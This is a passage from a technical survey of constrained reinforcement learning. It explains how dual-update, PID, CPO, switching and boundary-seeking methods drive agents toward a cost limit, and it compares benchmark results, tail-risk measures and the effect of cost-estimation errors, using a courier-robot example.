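The second part of their method is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than the multiplier that moves the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy. The controller subtracts this estimate before the disturbance has built up in the sum. Zhang and colleagues show that PID control is a special case of their rule. For a simplified model in which $\lambda$ directly drives the second derivative of the cost, they also prove that their rule has a smaller delay than pure integral control if the observer adapts fast enough. They report up to 74% fewer violations on standard benchmarks. The target still ends at the limit,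 so a successful controller of this kind brings the agent to the boundary more smoothly but leaves no more margin.

*CSPO* leaves the dual update alone and adds a correction to the policy's objective. The effective multiplier is

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2},$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of cost with respect to the policy's parameters and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to remove. The scaling comes from the shortest step back to the limit. For a courier robot with $p=0.8$ the violation is 9, and cost changes by 30 per unit of $p$, so the shortest step is $9/30=0.3$, which returns the robot to $p=0.5$. A steep cost calls for a small step and a shallow one for a large step. The correction vanishes for feasible policies, so the modified problem has the same KKT solutions as the original, and the extra term speeds up the return to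 the limit without moving the resting point.

A third design gives up that resting point unless its settings are right. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that, for a fixed policy, the exact minimiser of $\lambda(d-J_c)$ is all or nothing. It is 0 when the cost is under the limit and the largest permitted value when the cost is over. They replace this jump with a smooth response. When the multiplier is between its two extremes, it satisfies

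$$J_c+m(\lambda)-d=\frac{\lambda}{b}.$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of cost that gives more weight to episodes whose reward is high after the cost penalty is subtracted, and $b$ is a constant the designer sets. The multiplier becomes positive once $J_c+m(0)$ exceeds $d$, which can happen while the policy is still feasible.

The cost at which the agent then settles depends on $b$. Suppose the settings weight all of the courier's trips nearly equally, so that $m$ is close to $J_c$. The robot mixes its routes only at a multiplier of 0.2, which gives $2J_c=25+0.2/b$. It settles exactly at the limit of 25 when $b=0.008$, under it at 18.75 when $b=0.016$, and well over it at 37.5 when $b=0.004$. Yu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the constrained optimum when $b$ equals $\lambda^*/m(\lambda^*)$, a value the designer doesn't know in advance, and they bound the violation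 for other values. The method keeps no running sum of errors, so it can't correct a wrong choice of $b$.

### Reaching the limit without a learned multiplier

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) computes a fresh multiplier at each update instead of keeping a running sum. It does this by solving a small constrained problem around the current policy, looking for the change in behaviour that raises estimated reward the most under two conditions. The predicted cost must be at most $d$, and the new policy must stay within a "trust region", meaning that its action probabilities are within a set distance $\delta$ of the old policy's. For small steps, the predicted reward and cost are linear in the change of parameters, so the algorithm can solve the problem quickly.

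For example, a courier robot starts at $p=0.2$ and can change $p$ by at most 0.12 per update. The first two updates raise $p$ to 0.32 and 0.44, at costs of 19.6 and 23.2. The cost limit does not restrict either step, so the multiplier is 0. A third full step would cost 26.8, which is over the limit, so CPO takes a shorter step to $p=0.5$. The multiplier at this update is $6/30=0.2$, the ratio of the reward slope to the cost slope, which is also the optimal multiplier for the full problem. Further updates leave $p$ unchanged. Complementary slackness holds in each update's small problem, so when the cost limit prevents a higher reward, the solution uses the whole predicted budget.

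A policy with many parameters can keep improving at the cost limit by changing its behaviour to raise reward while leaving predicted cost unchanged. If an error takes the policy over the limit and no step within the trust region would bring it back, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO drove the cost "almost directly to the limit", while the dual-update baseline often overshot or undershot it. In most of these tasks, CPO controlled an inflated cost, which was the real cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. The added estimate was meant to absorb approximation errors. When the inflated cost reaches the limit, the real cost is still somewhat below it.

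The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this behaviour. After an update the true cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from acting once under the new policy and then following the old one. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the second term is about $1400\,\epsilon$, so even an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 permits an excess of 140. This is a worst case, and real errors are usually far smaller. The updates nevertheless aim at the limit itself, so an error in the predicted cost can take the policy over it.

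### Methods that switch between reward and cost

A simpler way to avoid a learned multiplier is to alternate between increasing reward and decreasing cost. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) estimates the current policy's cost at every iteration. If the estimate is at most the limit plus a small tolerance, the next step only increases reward. Otherwise it only decreases cost. The algorithm returns a policy picked at random from those that met this threshold. The argument for alternating is that it is faster, since a multiplier that has grown large keeps penalising cost for many updates after the policy becomes feasible.

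With steps of equal size, this rule also keeps the policy near the limit. A courier robot that changes $p$ by 0.1 per step, with no tolerance, climbs to 0.5, goes over to 0.6, and returns to 0.5. Suppose instead that its cost-reducing steps are three times as large, perhaps because the gradient of cost is steeper. It then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and climbs through 0.4 and 0.5 back to 0.6. The policies that pass the test have $p$ equal to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with an average cost of 22 and an average reward of 6.4. The algorithm satisfies the constraint but leaves 3 units unspent on average, and its rule does not correct for this.

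Fan and colleagues point out that feasibility is a one-sided test. A policy well below the cost limit and a policy at the limit both pass, so the test gives no guidance on how much of the budget to use. Only the reward steps move the agent towards the limit, and it can stop short if those steps are small or the run ends early. In their comparison on one navigation task, CRPO settled well inside the limit.

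This comes from finite training and approximate updates, since switching methods do better in theory. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a separate parameter for every state and action, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations. When $\lambda^*$ is positive, a nearly optimal feasible policy has almost no slack, so a switching method that meets the theorem's conditions must also approach the limit in the long run.

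### Pulling the policy to the limit from both sides

Fan and colleagues' own algorithm builds the boundary theorem into the update. It splits the change in the policy's parameters into two parts. The first part is the reward gradient $g_r$ with its component along the cost gradient $g_c$ removed, so following it raises reward and, for small steps, leaves cost unchanged. The second part moves along the cost gradient by an amount proportional to the distance from the limit. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the update direction is

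$$g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c\;-\;\kappa\,(J_c-d)\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull. Above the limit the last term lowers cost. Below the limit its sign reverses and it raises cost.

The courier robot can adjust only $p$, and any change in $p$ alters cost, so the first part of the update is zero and only the pull remains. At $p=0.2$ the cost is 9 under the limit, and the update increases $p$ at a rate of $9\kappa$. At $p=0.8$ the cost is 9 over, and the update decreases $p$ at the same rate. From either side, $p$ settles at $1/2$. A robot that could also change its speed would use the first part too, slowing slightly where pedestrians are dense and speeding up slightly where they are few, at the same total cost.

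The update is equivalent to a gradient step on the Lagrangian with an implied multiplier, which for the courier robot is $0.2+\kappa(J_c-25)/30$. With $\kappa=1$ and $p=0.2$, this multiplier is $-0.1$, so the update rewards the robot for incurring cost. The dual update can never do this because its multiplier stops at zero, where it no longer pushes the policy towards the limit, however much slack remains.

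Fan and colleagues prove that $J_c-d$ converges to zero from either side, assuming exact gradients, suitably shrinking steps and a cost gradient that never vanishes. The proof does not require the constraint to be binding, so the update can make the policy worse when the limit is generous. Suppose the limit is 45 and the robot can take either the fast route or a longer tour of the market that earns 8 and costs 60. The best policy is always to take the fast route, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 40. The boundary-seeking update would mix in the longer tour one day in four to bring the cost up to 45, which lowers the reward to 9.5 and exposes pedestrians to more risk. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the KKT conditions at the end point only if that point is also a local maximum of reward among feasible policies.

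The practical version of the algorithm estimates the distance from the limit with a cost critic, a network trained to predict future cost, and corrects the prediction with the average cost of the latest batch. Fan and colleagues call this estimator a heuristic and claim no convergence guarantee for this version. On their one test task, the algorithm kept the cost closer to the limit than CRPO did and earned more reward.

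## What do trained deep safe-RL agents do in practice?

The boundary theorem predicts that the best policy has a cost exactly at the limit $d$ when the constraint is binding, and most training methods push the cost towards $d$ too. In published benchmarks, however, only some trained agents end up close to the limit. Others stay well below it, and some exceed it, occasionally by a factor of more than ten. The task and the training settings affect the final cost at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

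### How researchers measure the final cost

Most of the reported numbers come from one family of simulated robot tasks. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes Safety Gym (2019) as the field's first standard set of environments, and Safety-Gymnasium (2023) as an extension with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Researchers train each algorithm several times with different random seeds, then report the average reward and cost of the resulting policies. An episode typically lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. The usual limit on an episode's total cost is 25, so a policy at the limit is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps.

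Many studies also train an agent without a limit to check that the limit matters. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) did this with a simulated racing car that incurs a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a barrier. On an empty track, an agent trained with PPO and no limit had a cost of 0, so a limit of 25 made no difference. Its cost was 217 with four cones on the track and 269 with eight concrete barricades.

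*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six games built on the engine of the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees only the screen. In Volcanic Venture, for example, it collects items and incurs one unit of cost for each step it spends on lava. At the easiest level, the unconstrained agent's cost was roughly two to ten times the limit in every game. It also earned more reward in every game than an agent with a PID-controlled multiplier. The PID agent earned about 5% less in Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down a cave and injuries from falls count as cost, and 45% less in Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at enemies who move among bystanders.

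### Agents that track the limit

Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps with five seeds, and averaged the last ten measurements of each run. Judging by where the costs settled, the cost limits were 50 in three of the games and 5 in the other three. The final costs at the easiest level were as follows.

| Game | Apparent limit | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control |
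|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 109.3 | 52.4 | 49.8 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 172.9 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 475.6 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 52.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

PPO-Lagrangian uses the ordinary dual update. Across all games and levels, its cost ended above the limit in 15 of 18 cases, usually by 4% to 14%, and once at 9.7 against a limit of 5. Tomilin and colleagues attribute its inconsistency to the constant adjustment of the multiplier. With PID control, the cost ended within about 5% of the limit in 16 of 18 cases and below it in the other two.

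On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian's cost also followed the limit when the limit was raised or lowered. Tighter limits gave lower rewards, though not always in proportion. A fixed penalty, which subtracts the weighted cost from the reward, sets no cost limit. In Precipice Plunge, penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 gave final costs of 408, 399, 2.3 and 1.2. The agent switched from jumping to climbing somewhere between weights of 0.5 and 1, much as the courier robot switches routes at a weight of 0.2.

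A second set of results, from robot navigation, also follows the limit. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) compared their own method with five existing algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They ran 100 test episodes per seed after training, with five seeds, so the figures describe the finished policies rather than a mixture of earlier ones. Four of the existing algorithms combine SAC or TD3, standard learning methods that reuse old experience, with either the ordinary dual update ("Lag") or PID control. The fifth, CVPO, computes an improved policy in a separate constrained step and trains the network to imitate it.

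In the PointGoal1 task, a small robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Liu and colleagues trained every method at three cost limits.

| Limit | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | SAC-PID | TD3-PID | CVPO | SAC-SGPC | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 26.5 | 23.1 | 24.9 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

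The average cost of the five existing algorithms was 4.6 at a limit of 5, 13.1 at a limit of 15 and 24.0 at a limit of 25. Since the cost moves with the limit, the constraint is evidently active. CVPO spent the extra budget even though it gained little reward from it. Its reward rose only from 25.8 to 26.8 as its cost rose from 7.3 to 24.9, which is about 0.06 of reward per unit of cost.

The same five algorithms also stayed close to a limit of 25 on two other navigation tasks. Their average cost was 25.0 when a car-like robot had to reach goals and 22.2 when the small robot had to press buttons.

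Fan and colleagues propose reporting boundary proximity, $|\hat C-d|$, which is the distance between the average cost in evaluation, $\hat C$, and the limit, $d$. On PointGoal1, their boundary-seeking method had the lowest boundary proximity of the three methods they compared. For the results of Liu and colleagues at a limit of 25, boundary proximity is 0.1 for CVPO, 3.7 for SAC-Lag and 15.4 for TD3-SGPC. The measure doesn't show whether the cost is above or below the limit. Costs of 15 and 35 both score 10, although only the second is a violation, so a reader also needs the cost itself.

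### Agents that stop inside the limit

Fan and colleagues also tested ESPO on PointGoal1. ESPO chooses each update from the angle between the reward and cost gradients. As with CRPO, its cost settled well below the limit, and it earned less reward than their own method. The angle shows whether reward and cost conflict, but not how much of the budget is left.

They also calculate what a small part of the slack is worth. When the two gradients $g_r$ and $g_c$ point in broadly the same direction, spending a fraction $\beta$ of the slack raises reward by approximately

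$$\beta\,(d-J_c)\,\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}.$$

For the courier robot, reward rises by 6 and cost by 30 per unit of $p$, so the shadow price is $6/30=0.2$ reward per unit of cost. A robot with 9 units of slack would gain 0.9 reward by using half of it. For a deep agent, this ratio depends on the current policy, and when it is small, stopping inside the limit sacrifices little reward. Fan and colleagues tested one task and say that their result does not imply a general ranking.

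The two versions of Liu and colleagues' own method used about half of the cost limit or less on PointGoal1. For each state in a training batch, the method tries small random changes to the agent's action and looks for one that lowers the predicted cost enough to justify its size. It then pulls the policy towards the changed action. A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It grows whenever the search finds an improvement and, unlike the ordinary multiplier, never shrinks.

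The search also leaves slack because it compares each action's predicted future cost with the limit, while the original problem limits only the average cost. The courier robot's fast route has a predicted cost of 40, which exceeds the limit of 25 whatever the robot does on other days. If the slow route is among the changes the search considers, the method pushes the robot towards taking it every day, at a cost of 10. Liu and colleagues prove that the original problem's optimum also solves their modified problem if that optimum is feasible there. The half-and-half courier policy isn't feasible, so the guarantee does not apply.

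The reward lost to this slack varies by task. On PointGoal1, TD3-SGPC earned 23.3 at a cost of 9.6, while TD3-Lag earned 23.5 at a cost of 24.1. On the car navigation task, SAC-SGPC earned 31.8 and SAC-Lag 34.8, a loss of about 9%. When a two-legged robot had to run under a speed limit, SAC-SGPC earned 2,831 at a cost of 1.5, while the best of the five existing algorithms earned 2,680 at a cost of 14.1. The existing algorithms were therefore well short of the best feasible policy on that task, and the difference had little to do with unspent budget.

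Some of the slack in the Doom games came from incomplete learning. At the hardest level of Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones while the lights go off periodically. An agent trained only on this level for 300 million steps earned a reward of 6.7 at a cost of 3.9, against a limit of 5. Another agent, trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, earned 18.8 at a cost of 4.9, so a better policy existed and used almost the whole budget.

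In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons back to a base, and overloading it adds cost and slows it down. At the hardest level, the methods that enforce a limit ended with costs of 30 to 38, below the limit of 50. The unconstrained agent had a cost of 118 but earned a reward of only 2.0, less than the 2.8 of the agent with PID control. Unlike in the other games, removing the limit did not help, because none of the agents had found a way to turn extra cost into reward.

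### Agents that overshoot

On the racing track with eight barricades, Tetteh and Fleming compared ten set-ups that enforce a cost limit of 25, and eight ended above it. CPO had a cost of 36 and PPO-Lagrangian 56, while PID control reached 23. All three earned less than 1 point of reward, while other set-ups earned 22 to 64 with an added reward bonus from an image model. Training lasted only one million steps, and each policy update used about two episodes, so the cost estimates used to adjust the multiplier were noisy.

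Their own method uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to rate how dangerous each camera frame looks. The rating enters the dual update as a warning that can arrive before a collision:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_1\,(J_c-d)+\eta_2\,(\bar c-\tau),$$

where $\bar c$ is the average danger rating, between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\lambda$ settles at a positive value, the two changes cancel and $J_c=d-(\eta_2/\eta_1)(\bar c-\tau)$. With their settings of $\eta_1=0.035$, $\eta_2=0.01$ and $\tau=0.5$, the new term can move the resting cost by at most 0.14. The measured costs were 40.7 without it and 40.2 with it, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. It may still raise the multiplier sooner in early training, as they report. A further change, which weakens the image signal on ambiguous frames, brought the cost down to 22.5 but halved the reward,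 from 63.8 to 31.8.

Eckel and colleagues found larger excesses on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and three seeds. In PointCircle1, a robot earns reward for moving around a circle while staying inside a boundary, and in HopperVelocity, a one-legged robot must hop forward under a speed limit. SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a barrier function that penalises the policy more steeply as its cost nears the limit. WCSAC applies the limit to the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

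| Algorithm | PointCircle1 | PointGoal1 | HopperVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 13 | 43 | 19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75 | 27 | 15 |
| WCSAC | 93 | 42 | 75 |
| SAC-LB | 120 | 65 | 369 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 182 | 57 | 265 |

Twelve of the 15 costs exceed the limit. Each figure comes from ten test episodes per policy, so small differences mean little, but ten episodes are enough to show that a cost of 182 exceeds the limit of 25. The policies with the highest costs also earned the most reward. On PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian earned 57.5, while CPO, the only method within the limit, earned 35.5.

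A policy can also settle above the limit. Eckel and colleagues designed a small test, Circle2D, in which the agent moves towards the centre of a circular forbidden area, with a cost limit of 5 per episode of up to 50 steps. At the two hardest levels, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through the forbidden area at an average cost of 9.0, and the worst half of its episodes averaged the same. The dual update should keep raising the multiplier here. But an agent that repeats nearly the same path learns little about lower-cost ones, so a higher penalty does not help it find them.

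Overshooting also occurred in the Doom games, where agents otherwise kept to the cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues replaced PPO with TRPO, an older algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. In Precipice Plunge, the two TRPO-based methods ended with costs of 309 and 299 against a limit of about 50. They describe the TRPO versions as meeting the threshold, but their own figures contradict this for Precipice Plunge.

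### Is hovering at the limit typical?

How often trained agents end near the cost limit depends on the experiment. The table gives the number of average costs that ended within 15% of the limit, which for a limit of 25 means between 21.25 and 28.75. The 15% band is arbitrary, but the differences between the rows are large.

| Experiment | Average costs within 15% of the limit |
|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues: PPO-Lagrangian and PID control, 18 game levels | 32 of 36 |
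| Liu and colleagues: five existing algorithms, three navigation tasks | 13 of 15 |
| Liu and colleagues: the same algorithms, five running tasks | 5 of 25 |
| Tetteh and Fleming: ten constrained set-ups, barricade track | 2 of 10 |
| Eckel and colleagues: five algorithms, three tasks | 1 of 15 |

The navigation and running tasks used the same algorithms and cost limit, so the difference in results may come from how cost depends on behaviour. A running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Its total cost per episode is almost zero if it runs steadily just below that speed, and close to 1,000 if it runs steadily just above it. To reach a cost of 25, it must exceed the speed limit on one step in forty, and a small change in the policy can upset this balance. A navigating robot can adjust its cost more gradually by cutting corners more or less closely.

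Training settings also affect cost. SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 had an average cost of 21 in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 57 in Eckel and colleagues', with the same cost limit. On the hopping task, the costs were 17 and 265. Eckel and colleagues trained for longer, so too little training doesn't explain their higher costs. Implementations of the same algorithm differ in many details, so the algorithm's name alone doesn't reliably predict the cost it will reach.

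Averaging over seeds can also make agents appear to stay near the cost limit when no individual agent does. At level 2 of Circle2D, with a limit of 5, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 6.3 and WCSAC 3.5. Both averages are close to the limit, but they combine runs that ignored the forbidden area and clearly exceeded the limit with runs that settled on a cost of 0.

The average cost can also exceed the limit when most of the trained policies satisfy it. On one running task, Liu and colleagues report a cost of 195 for SAC-Lag, with a standard deviation of 389 over 500 episodes. Four policies with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of about 976 would give almost exactly these figures. The table doesn't break the result down by seed, but this is a natural reading of it. If so, four of the five policies were feasible even though the average cost was nearly eight times the limit.

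Whether a method appears to stay within the cost limit can depend on a few seeds. Tetteh and Fleming's full method had an average cost of 30.5 over three seeds. A recalibrated version averaged 22.5 over five seeds, four of which were within the limit.

Reaching the limit also doesn't prove that a policy is good, since many poor policies use the whole budget. At level 2 of Armament Burden, the agent with PID control earned a reward of 5.5 at a cost of 50.3. An agent trained with a simple fixed penalty earned 7.6 at a cost of only 6.2, and a human player, who had a larger set of actions available, earned 16.9 at a cost of 31.5. On PointGoal1, Eckel and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian agent ended close to the limit, with a reward of −1.6 at a cost of 27, while SAC-Lagrangian earned 25.7 at a cost of 57.

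The evidence suggests that an agent's average cost usually ends close to the limit, either slightly above or slightly below it, if the agent would exceed the limit without a constraint, its cost responds smoothly to changes in behaviour, and the multiplier has time to settle. Outside these conditions, the limit is a poor predictor of the final cost.

### What an average at the limit means for one episode

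An agent with an average cost of exactly 25 may rarely have an episode that costs 25. If each of the courier robot's routes always costs its mean, half of its deliveries cost 40, which exceeds the limit by 15, and the other half cost 10. Another policy could cost nothing in 95% of episodes and 500 in the remaining 5%. It also averages 25 and exceeds the limit less often, but by 475 each time.

| Cost of episodes | Average | Standard deviation | Share above 25 | Average of worst half | Average of worst 5% |
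|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 40 or 10, equally often | 25 | 15 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 500 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 25 | 109 | 5% | 50 | 500 |

All three policies meet the constraint equally well. The second looks worst by the share of episodes above the limit, and the third looks worst by the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. A designer who cares about single episodes has to decide which measure matters.

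A limit on average cost still restricts how often high-cost episodes can occur. Costs can't be negative, so if a fraction $q$ of episodes have a cost of at least $k$ times the limit $d$, they contribute at least $qkd$ to the average. A feasible policy therefore has $q\le 1/k$, which is Markov's inequality. If the limit is 25, at most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more.

Tetteh and Fleming tested agents on MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using roads that the agents had not seen in training. With medium traffic, 51% of the PPO-Lagrangian agents' episodes had a cost above 25, and 41% had a cost above 100. Their average cost was therefore at least $0.41\times100+0.10\times25=43.5$, well over the limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method reduced the two shares to 35% and 26%, which still implies an average of at least 28. With both methods, most episodes with a cost above 25 also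 had a cost above 100.

On the racing track, their full method exceeded the limit in 18% of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 8%. The average cost could still be below 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran these tests deterministically, whereas in training the agent sampled its actions at random. A policy that needs randomness to stay at the limit may therefore have a different average cost in such a test, as the courier robot would if it always took its more likely route.

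Liu and colleagues report the standard deviation of cost over their 500 test episodes. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the five existing algorithms had average costs of 21 to 27 and standard deviations of 22 to 25, so their policies did not have a cost of about 25 in every episode. The average and standard deviation don't distinguish between the other possibilities. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half would have an average and standard deviation of 25, and so would many policies with a long tail of rare, high-cost episodes.

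Among the navigation tasks, CPO on the car task had the widest spread in cost, with an average of 29.6 and a standard deviation of 108.5. If every episode cost either nothing or some fixed amount, about 7% of episodes would cost about 430 each. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but it must include some episodes with costs in the hundreds. It resembles the third row of the table more than the courier robot's.

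On PointGoal1, Liu and colleagues' own method had lower averages, of 12.6 and 9.6, and smaller standard deviations, of 17 and 13, but the standard deviations were still larger than the averages. Lowering the average made the bad episodes less severe but did not make individual episodes predictable.

Eckel and colleagues report the conditional value at risk at level 0.5, which is the average cost of the worst half of episodes. Subtracting it from twice the overall average gives the average cost of the better half. On PointGoal1, CPO averaged 42.6 overall and 85.2 in the worst half, so the better half had zero cost. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 27 overall and 49 in the worst half, which leaves about 5 for the better half. SAC-Lagrangian averaged 83 in the worst half and 31 in the better half, so even its better episodes exceeded the limit on average.

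Cost varied much less between episodes for the hopping robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 15.1 overall and 15.2 over the worst half of episodes. How much cost varies between episodes therefore depends partly on the task, and the navigation tasks are more random because their layouts of goals and hazards vary.

The worst half of episodes is a broad definition of a tail. Its average cost can't exceed twice the overall mean, because its total can't exceed the total for all episodes. For the worst fraction $\alpha$, the bound is $1/\alpha$ times the mean, so the worst 5% can average up to 20 times the mean. If a policy averages 25, one episode in twenty could cost 500 while the worst half averages no more than 50. In Sauté RL's comparison on the car task, the worst tenth of episodes had high costs despite modest averages, which shows why a smaller fraction is more revealing.

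Training on a tail measure does not guarantee control of the tail. WCSAC is trained to keep the average cost of the worst half of outcomes within the limit, but in Eckel and colleagues' tests that average was 140 on PointCircle1, 73 on PointGoal1 and 76 on the hopping task, above the limit in all three cases.

The total cost of an episode also doesn't show how the unsafe steps are arranged. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar totals, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with no more than three. They argue that a long stay in a forbidden area is more harmful than several brief touches of its edge. Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then averages the highest value from each batch of training episodes. On the robot tasks, they used only the worst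 10% of batches.

In the last third of training on PointCircle1, this measure was 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore had much longer unsafe stretches in its worst batches, although its final cost of 75 was less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's 182. Part of the gap arises because the measure takes the highest value in each batch, and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on this task while SAC-Lagrangian collected only one. The highest of 20 values tends to be larger than a single value even if the two agents behave identically. Comparing equal numbers of episodes would remove this advantage for SAC-Lagrangian.

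## How does an error in the cost estimate become a real violation?

A learning agent estimates its cost from its latest few episodes or from a cost critic. This estimate is rougher than the one researchers can get for a finished policy by averaging its costs over hundreds of episodes. The agent keeps accepting more cost to gain reward until its estimate reaches the limit, so if the estimate is too low, the true cost is already over the limit when the agent stops.

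### The violation equals the underestimate

Let $\hat J_c(\pi)$ be the estimated cost of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its true cost. For any policy,

$$J_c(\pi)-d=\bigl(J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)\bigr)-\bigl(d-\hat J_c(\pi)\bigr).$$

The first bracket is the underestimate, and the second is the policy's apparent slack. When the policy's estimated cost equals the budget, the apparent slack is zero, so the violation equals the underestimate. Only the chosen policy's error contributes directly to the violation, but errors for other policies affect which policy is chosen.

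Suppose the courier robot's limit is 25 and it estimates the fast route's cost as 32 instead of 40, perhaps because its data came mostly from quiet mornings. Its estimate of 10 for the slow route is correct. It solves $10+22p=25$ for the probability of going fast and gets $p=15/22$, or 68%. The true cost is then $10+30\times 15/22\approx 30.5$, which is 5.5 over the limit. The robot underestimates its policy's average cost by the same 5.5, because the fast route's estimate is 8 too low and the robot takes that route on 68% of days.

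The robot's reward rises above the most it can earn within the budget, from 7 to 8.1. The extra 1.1 is the violation times the shadow price of 0.2. Training appears to have gone well because the estimated cost is exactly 25 and the reward is higher than expected.

The same error might do no harm if there is more slack. At a limit of 45, the robot always goes fast, with an estimated cost of 32 and a true cost of 40. The apparent slack of 13 covers the error of 8, leaving 5. At a limit of 35, the robot still always goes fast, with an apparent slack of 3. Its true cost is 40, so the violation is $8-3=5$. The constraint is binding in reality, but the multiplier falls to zero because the estimated cost is under the limit. A designer who uses the multiplier to check whether the limit matters would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

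The dual update doesn't correct an error in the cost estimate if it uses the same estimate, because it only brings the average estimated cost to the limit. An agent can correct the error by measuring the cost of its current policy in new episodes.

### Errors that average zero

Suppose the estimate of the fast route's cost is 8 too low in half of all training runs and 8 too high in the other half, so it is right on average.

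| Estimated cost of the fast route | Share of fast trips | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68% | 30.5 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 50% | 25 | 7 |
| 48 | 39% | 21.8 | 6.4 |

Half of the runs violate the limit. The average true cost over the runs is 26.1, so the average is also above the limit even though the errors cancel. The reason is that the robot responds more strongly to an underestimate than to an overestimate. If the error in the estimate is $e$, the robot goes fast with probability $15/(30+e)$, and its true cost is

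$$10+\frac{450}{30+e}\;\approx\;25-\frac{e}{2}+\frac{e^2}{60}.$$

The middle term cancels over errors of $+8$ and $-8$, but the last term is positive for both and comes to about 1.1, close to the exact excess of 1.15. The excess grows faster than the error. With errors of $+16$ and $-16$, the lower estimate is 24, so the robot always goes fast and incurs a cost of 40. The higher estimate leads to a cost of 19.8, and the average is 29.9.

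When the constraint binds, more data makes violations smaller but not much rarer. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for an agent that plans with sample averages in place of the true quantities, the error in the estimated best reward is approximately normal in large samples and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. They don't analyze feasibility, but the courier robot example shows what to expect. When its constraint binds, the true cost scatters almost symmetrically around the limit, so about half of the runs violate it however large $n$ is. Four times as much data halves the size of the typical violation. If the constraint is slack, the frequency of violations falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

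Choosing among several policies adds another bias. Suppose a designer has ten candidate policies, each with a true cost of 30, and estimates each cost separately with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 5. Any one of them looks feasible if its error is below $-5$, which happens with probability 16%. The probability that at least one looks feasible is

$$1-0.841^{10}=0.82.$$

If these policies earn 8 and the best policy known to be feasible earns 7, then in 82% of cases the designer picks a policy that violates the limit by 5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the chosen policy's estimate is far too low, since policies that pass have an average estimated cost of about 22.4, which is 7.6 below their true cost.

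A second estimate from new episodes would expose most of these mistakes, because its errors are independent of the original choice. The chosen policy would pass again only 16% of the time. Reusing the old episodes would repeat the original error.

Training compares far more than ten policies. Successive policies are similar and often share data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker than it would be with the same number of independent estimates. The effect is still in the same direction, because the agent searches for high reward among policies that look feasible, and when the constraint is binding, every policy with more reward than the constrained optimum is infeasible.

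### Why cost critics predict too little

Many agents use a cost critic to judge individual actions. The critic's prediction $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ estimates the discounted total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. These predictions tend to be too low, according to *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

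Both start from the same inequality. If each prediction equals the true value plus noise $\epsilon_a$ that averages zero, then

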